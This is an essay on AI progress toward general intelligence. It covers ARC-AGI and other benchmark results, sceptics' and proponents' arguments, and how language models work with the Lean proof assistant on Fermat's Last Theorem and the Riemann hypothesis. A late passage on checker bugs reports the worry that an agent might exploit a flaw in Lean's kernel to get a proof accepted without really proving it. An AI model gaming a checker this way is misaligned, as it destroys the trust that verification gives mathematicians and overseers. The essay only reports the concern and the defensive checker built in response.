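A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 takes a person about 30 seconds, and one in ARC-AGI-2 takes about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the keys do and how to win. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so a player who blindly tries everything scores low.

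| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best AI systems | below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% when it keeps its reasoning |
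| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% when it keeps its reasoning |

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, meaning that each task was solved by at least one of its testers.

According to the latest figures, in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for the grand prize. High scores have also become cheap. The 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard by running an openly available language model on four graphics chips for twelve hours. Several copies of the model write small programs to transform the grids, then test the programs on the examples. In 2019, Chollet expected roughly this kind of solution,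 although he imagined that people would first design a special language for the programs.

The results on ARC-AGI-2 are weaker evidence of learning than they look. The foundation believes that the leading models had in effect practised on such puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 solved one, its reasoning referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6. ARC uses those codes, but neither they nor ARC appeared in the prompt. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. Chollet had wanted to rule out skill gained through this kind of extensive practice.

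ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to practise for, because its private games differ more from the public ones. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a system that was refuting mathematical conjectures. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score.

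Memory explains part of the jump. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies on equal terms, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under it with 81.2%. But keeping the reasoning seems closer to how people play, since they normally remember why they made their last move.

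By ARC Prize's own measure, GPT-6 Astra learned the games more efficiently than people. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The runs cost about $19,000 when the model's reasoning was kept and $26,000 when it was not. More reasoning made a run cheaper because the model finished in fewer moves.

That result is remarkable, but the test counts only moves inside the game. It doesn't count how long the model thinks between moves or what it learned in training, which Chollet's definition puts in the denominator. The scores don't show how many similar games the model had already practised, but the model can now work out the rules and goal of a game it has not seen, which no system could do well a year earlier.

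### A hard exam and an easy one

Scores on other tests have also risen rapidly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The exam tests mostly expert knowledge and reasoning, so by Chollet's standard much of this skill could come from training data or built-in knowledge rather than general intelligence.

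Longer tasks are harder to prepare for. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured software tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. In March 2025 they found that the best model could complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Success half the time is a low standard, though, and in the same study the tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long.

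*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests how consistently models answer easy questions. It has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They are in groups of four, which test the same skill with small changes. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these results, the paper estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

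The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, where the highest score was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The weakest model tested fell from 69% to 19%.

Four people tried the original question in each group, without tools, and their answers were right 90.8% of the time. The best models made fewer mistakes on a single try, even though the researchers had kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right. Nobody tested whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent mistakes, would manage it only about 21% of the time, though a person who had understood a question once would presumably do better on the repeats.

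However, people and models made different kinds of mistakes. In the wider set of questions from which the exam was drawn, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following. The models showed the reverse pattern, and about 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading an image. This fits Marvin Minsky's remark, quoted by Mitchell, that "easy things are hard". In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and gave the textbook solution to a familiar riddle or accepted a false premise. One would expect such errors from a system that relies too much on what it has seen before.

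### The sceptics' case in late 2026

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long complained that neural networks are unreliable outside familiar cases. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he argues that success on benchmarks doesn't entail artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his view, people who infer one from the other confuse "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence" with the real thing.

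Kelly and colleagues' results support the complaint about reliability but suggest that the problem is becoming less serious. On the strict measure, scores rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. No score could settle the complaint about approximations, but if an approximation eventually did everything the real thing does, Marcus would have to say what it still lacked.

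Some sceptical arguments relied on low scores that did not last. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) took the "persistent difficulty" of large networks with ARC as confirmation that their design does not favour systematic thought. By December, the difficulty was largely gone. A defender of the paper could reply, as a defender of Darwiche could, that search and written programs deserve part of the credit, but would then be conceding that the complete systems can do the task.

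Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, objects more fundamentally to how language models learn. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to imitate what people would say and do, rather than learning from what actually happens. People and animals act, see the result and adjust. Sutton thinks a machine should learn the same way for as long as it operates, and that language models are the wrong starting point for this.

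Part of the objection was already out of date, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on the results of its own attempts. A model that plays ARC-AGI-3 also learns from the results of its moves, but in a limited way. In Frieder's system, each agent tests hypotheses about a game and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Playing the test games does not change the network's weights, so everything the agent learns from them stays in its files and its current context.

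Researchers call the ability to keep acquiring skills without losing old ones *continual learning*. Notes may be enough when a job consists of facts and procedures, such as the conventions of a company's software. They are less promising for skills that people can't put into words, and Dreyfus thought most expertise was of this kind. Developers can train a new version on records of past work, but that updates every copy together instead of letting each one learn as it works. Sutton's objection therefore still has some force.

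Yann LeCun argues that predicting text can't give a machine a good model of the physical world. He wants machines to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, by predicting what will happen in abstract terms that leave out unpredictable detail. He has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time must go wrong in long answers, because each token adds another chance of error.

The argument about long answers has not held up, because systems can check and correct themselves, as one did when it solved a million-move Tower of Hanoi without error. The evidence on whether systems have models of the world is mixed. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and using them to track the game and plan moves. These rules are a model of a world in the ordinary sense, although that world is a simple grid that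 changes only when the player moves. The errors in counting mugs and following arrows suggest that systems have more trouble with ordinary pictures, as LeCun would expect.

### How much does a child need?

By the usual estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. If intelligence is efficiency at learning, this difference looks decisive.

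LeCun has pointed out that the comparison changes if we count what children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, which makes about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model at the time. But successive images are mostly repetition, and blind children learn to talk too. Children also start with what evolution has built into their brains, and nobody knows how to count that in words.

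Small systems trained only on ARC puzzles give some evidence that today's methods can use less data. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solved roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 by training a network on each puzzle separately, with no other data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from the puzzles alone in an hour and a half. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a network with only 76 million weights scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch.

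Hand-written symbolic programs can be even cheaper to run. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. However, the programmers supplied its knowledge of objects and shapes, which would count against it under Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of similar accuracy can differ in cost by more than a thousandfold, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of efficiency.

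These results show that networks can learn a narrow kind of puzzle from little data, but none of the systems learned a language or general common sense that way. The sceptics' objection about data has probably weakened less than their others.

### The case that it has already happened

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that sceptics ask too much of machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards", judged fairly and without bias towards the human way of doing things, some machines have general intelligence. A person can be generally intelligent without knowing every subject, learning in the best possible way or avoiding every mistake, so it seems unfair to require these of a machine.

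Chen and colleagues first cite a 2025 version of Turing's game, in which interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time, and these were right 27% of the time. But the model had instructions to play a particular kind of young person, and without them interrogators picked it 36% of the time. Chen and colleagues also cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with new theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

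This is a good argument against the claim that machines have only narrow skills. It is less convincing about learning, since most of the evidence concerns what models can do after an enormous amount of training. The ARC-AGI-3 results, which came after the comment, provide some of the missing evidence about learning.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as knowledge, reasoning, vision and memory, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored almost nothing for storing new long-term memories, a weakness closely related to Sutton's complaint. This division makes it harder for great strength in one ability to hide the lack of another, but somebody who cares mainly about science might reasonably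 choose different weights.

### Facts, and the word "general"

Researchers can test several parts of this dispute by measuring how often a model fails at easy questions, how much data it needs to learn a new skill, and whether it gets better at a job by doing it. The ARC Prize Foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The designers look for tasks that current systems fail, so a low first score would show that such tasks exist, but not what share of human abilities machines lack.

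Chen and Marcus could agree on every score and still disagree about whether today's systems are generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people would call a clever teenager generally intelligent, but "AGI" often means a machine that can do nearly any job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that performance-based definitions risk being so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while Chollet's risks being so narrow that it measures a talent for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

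Chollet thinks general intelligence is a matter of degree. He compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to call someone fit in general, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Similarly, human intelligence is general across the tasks people care about but poor at many others, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how widely and efficiently a system can learn than when it became general.

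Surveys of researchers are hard to use for the same reason. According to Mitchell, the median answer in surveys from 2016 and 2018 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2060. In early 2025, 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those answers are older than most of the results above, and they also depend on the wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116.

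## Has statistical learning replaced logic or absorbed it?

Some of the best evidence for general intelligence in machines comes from mathematics, where learned systems often work with a proof assistant, a program built entirely on formal logic. How the two divide the work is therefore a good test of whether learning has replaced logic or absorbed it.

### A short proof in Lean

A whole number is even if it is twice some whole number. In Lean, the theorem that two even numbers have an even sum, together with a proof, can look like this:

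```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  refine ⟨k + m, ?_⟩
  rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before "by" states the theorem that if a = 2k for some k and b = 2m for some m, then a + b = 2n for some n. The last four lines prove it. The first two name k and m. The third sets n to k + m, which leaves a + b = 2(k + m) to prove. The fourth replaces a with 2k and b with 2m and multiplies out the bracket, which makes both sides identical.

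Choosing k + m is the only step that takes any thought. The proof could not be completed with k × m, for example. If a is 2 and b is 4, then k is 1 and m is 2, so twice k × m is 4, but a + b is 6.

Lean turns lines like these into a far more detailed proof and passes it to a small program called the *kernel*. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that no proof counts until the kernel has checked it. But the kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. If the author forgot the 2 in "a + b = 2 * n", the theorem would only claim that a + b equals some number, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

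### Learning from the checker

A language model can also write such lines, and Lean responds to each with either an error or a list of what remains to be proved. These results can serve as the training signal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so nobody has to grade the attempts or write a reference solution. The kernel's checks are almost never wrong, whereas the labels used to train a spam filter include people's mistakes.

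DeepMind's AlphaProof, the program that solved three Olympiad problems in 2024, learned this way. It needed far more theorems to practise on than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into many millions of formal statements. Translation mistakes did little harm, because the program could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

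AlphaProof then treated proof as a game, using the method of the chess program AlphaZero. The position was whatever remained to be proved, a move was a line of Lean, and a complete proof was a win. A neural network suggested moves and estimated how promising each position was, a search program looked ahead, and the network trained on the proofs the search found. When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it and trained on those until it could solve the original.

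People translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved a geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The contestants had nine hours for all six problems, but AlphaProof took up to three days on one. *Nature* published DeepMind's account in November 2025, according to a timeline from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

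By then, Olympiad problems no longer seemed to require any of this. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on that year's problems by writing proofs in English, without using Lean.

### Formalising what people had proved

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. His first version, from 1993, contained an error, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*).

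In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a multi-year project to formalise a more modern proof. His blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), explains that Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, so the mathematical ideas came from people.

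The agents struggled to organise themselves and lost track of the project as it grew, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*. They recovered after the researchers moved them to a platform that showed the proof as a graph of theorems, where each agent could see what others had finished and what to try next. People gave only limited mathematical guidance.

### New theorems

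The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 and that mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years. There are 78,498 primes below one million. The standard estimate is about 78,628, which is too high by 130. The hypothesis implies that for every x from 2,657 upwards, the error in this estimate is less than

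√x × ln x / 8π

For one million, that limit is about 550.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found by working in ordinary mathematics. Alpöge chose the approach, an analogy with a related solved problem, and Claude worked out much of the rest, including parts outside Alpöge's expertise. But he published the argument only in Lean, because a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean version has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

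A day later, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, the one in Lean's main library, Mathlib, which rules out a slip like the missing 2. The volunteers also ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them properly understood why.

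Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. It matches each number with exactly one number and is continuous in both directions. But its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero, so the match isn't smooth in both directions. Other functions do match the number line with itself smoothly. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to construct a space that matches the sphere continuously, but for which no match is smooth in both directions.

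OpenAI published six papers by the model, with two different proofs. The proof in the lead paper uses a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, and shows that it differs between the new spaces and the sphere. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that this proof follows a programme Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Nobody has yet formalised it, and Morrison jokes that it may therefore be nonsense. The other proof uses a different quantity, and Lean has checked it for one space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

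This mixture of checked and unchecked work is common. In October OpenAI had released a large set of results by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the model used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

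According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### Proofs about software

The same kind of checking works for programs. For example, someone could prove that a program for opening image files can't crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. But doing this by hand has been extremely slow. In the best-known case, checking an operating system core called seL4 took about 20 person-years.

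That is a different kind of assurance from anything in statistical learning theory. A generalisation bound limits only how often a program is wrong on cases from the same source as its training data. The proof about image files would cover every file up to the size limit, including any that an attacker has designed to cause a crash. It would not cover larger files, or properties that nobody specified.

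### What people built and what the models learned

People still make several parts of these systems by hand:

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Lean's logic and kernel | People wrote them |
| Definitions and statements in Mathlib | Mostly people, with expert review |
| Choice of theorem | Usually people |
| Overall strategy | People for Fermat's theorem, people and a model for the Riemann hypothesis |
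| Choice of each step | A learned model |
| Decision to accept a proof | The kernel, by fixed rules |

The hand-made parts took a lot of work. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the only people writing Lean's code for several years were Sebastian Ullrich and its creator, Leonardo de Moura.

Learning seems to have won at discovering proofs, with logic now a tool that learned systems use, as Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* would lead one to expect. Models now find proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and often nobody translates those proofs into Lean until afterwards. The models' own reasoning is not a series of formal deductions. But this account understates what logic contributes. Without a checker, Alpöge would have had a quarter of a million pages that no referee could get through, and mathematicians would have had little reason to believe him.

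Defenders of *neuro-symbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs, instead see their approach vindicated. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that machines need both. In 2025 he attributed part of the recent improvement in language models to their ability to write and run programs, which he counts as symbolic. AlphaProof fits his view well. It depended on a logic checker during training as well as at the end, and a hand-written search program selected which positions to explore.

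The computer scientist Henry Kautz has classified hybrids partly by which component calls which. In a 2020 lecture, he placed DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo among the systems in which a symbolic search calls a neural network. AlphaProof belongs there too. In most of the work of 2026, however, a language model controls the process and calls Lean when something needs checking. This is still a hybrid, but symbolic AI's founders expected hand-written symbols and rules to do the thinking. If any model that can run a program counts as neuro-symbolic, then almost every current chatbot does too, and the label is no longer much help in judging which side was right.

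### From producing thought to checking it

A third view is that logic's job has changed. Sun used a junction full of self-driving cars to argue that a rich enough model of the world needs little explicit reasoning, but the example also includes a pedestrian. The cars may no longer need a traffic light, while the pedestrian still does, because nobody on foot can inspect what hundreds of cars have computed. Sun concludes that "symbols are interfaces". People need them more, to state what they want from a machine and to check that they got it, even though machines may need them less for their own thinking.

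Avigad makes a similar case with a mayor who asks a chatbot to design a bridge. The chatbot can supply instructions and attractive pictures without any mathematics. But engineers will want calculations they can audit, and the council has to weigh traffic, cost and harm to some residents against each other. Avigad thinks mathematics is more than a language in which AI can explain its answers, because people often don't know what they want until they have reasoned about it together, and they need shared concepts and quantities to do that. He has a stake in the question, since he directs a centre at Carnegie Mellon devoted to Lean, but his argument doesn't depend on which proof assistant people use.

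The statement of a theorem works very well as an interface, because experts can read the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib and agree that it is stated correctly. The proof works less well, because a person can learn almost nothing from reading 17 million lines. Lean established that the theorem is true, but the theorem still has to be explained, so someone who shares Avigad's concern for human reasoning could fairly say that the work is only half done.

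Logic also still lets AI agents rely on each other's work. In the Fermat project, one agent could use a theorem that another had proved without rechecking the proof, because Lean had accepted it. An undetected error in one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems could have invalidated everything built on it. When a network is trained on a checker's results, logic also helps determine what the network learns. Sun accepts that machines will keep using symbols where they save computation, so these points add to the argument more than they refute it.

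Learned systems have in turn exposed flaws in the hand-built parts. In 2026, Breitner writes, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and for a while people found a number of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Still, he wrote a new checker, con-leche, and had it ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

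### McCarthy's hopes

McCarthy wanted a machine that people could improve by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside. Machines now take advice in sentences and act on what follows from it. A traveller can tell a chatbot that the car is at the repair shop, and the chatbot will suggest a taxi. But the sentences are in ordinary language, and the model learned from data how to draw conclusions from them. Alpöge advised Claude to look for something like the solution of a related problem, advice that would have been almost impossible to express in the notation of 1959.

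Learned models have also supplied what McCarthy's deductive programs lacked most, a way to choose which facts to use. McCarthy picked the 17 premises for the trip to the airport himself. A model that writes a proof in Lean has to pick a few useful theorems from the more than 200,000 in Mathlib, and the rules of logic don't determine which ones to pick. It can still use each theorem for any number of purposes, as McCarthy wanted for facts about cars. He published a proposal in 1962 for programs that check mathematical proofs, so he might have been pleased with this part of the outcome.

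His hope that people could correct a machine by changing one sentence has only partly come true. If someone changes a definition in Mathlib, Lean rechecks every proof that depends on it and lists the ones that fail. If someone corrects a chatbot, it usually changes its answer, but nothing guarantees that it will revise every other conclusion that relied on the mistake.

McCarthy also wanted logic to cover ordinary life, but it has made much less progress there. Proof assistants work best where people have agreed on exact definitions, as they have for prime numbers and memory errors. A formal proof that a plan will get someone across a river would still need a premise that no fence runs down the middle of the river.
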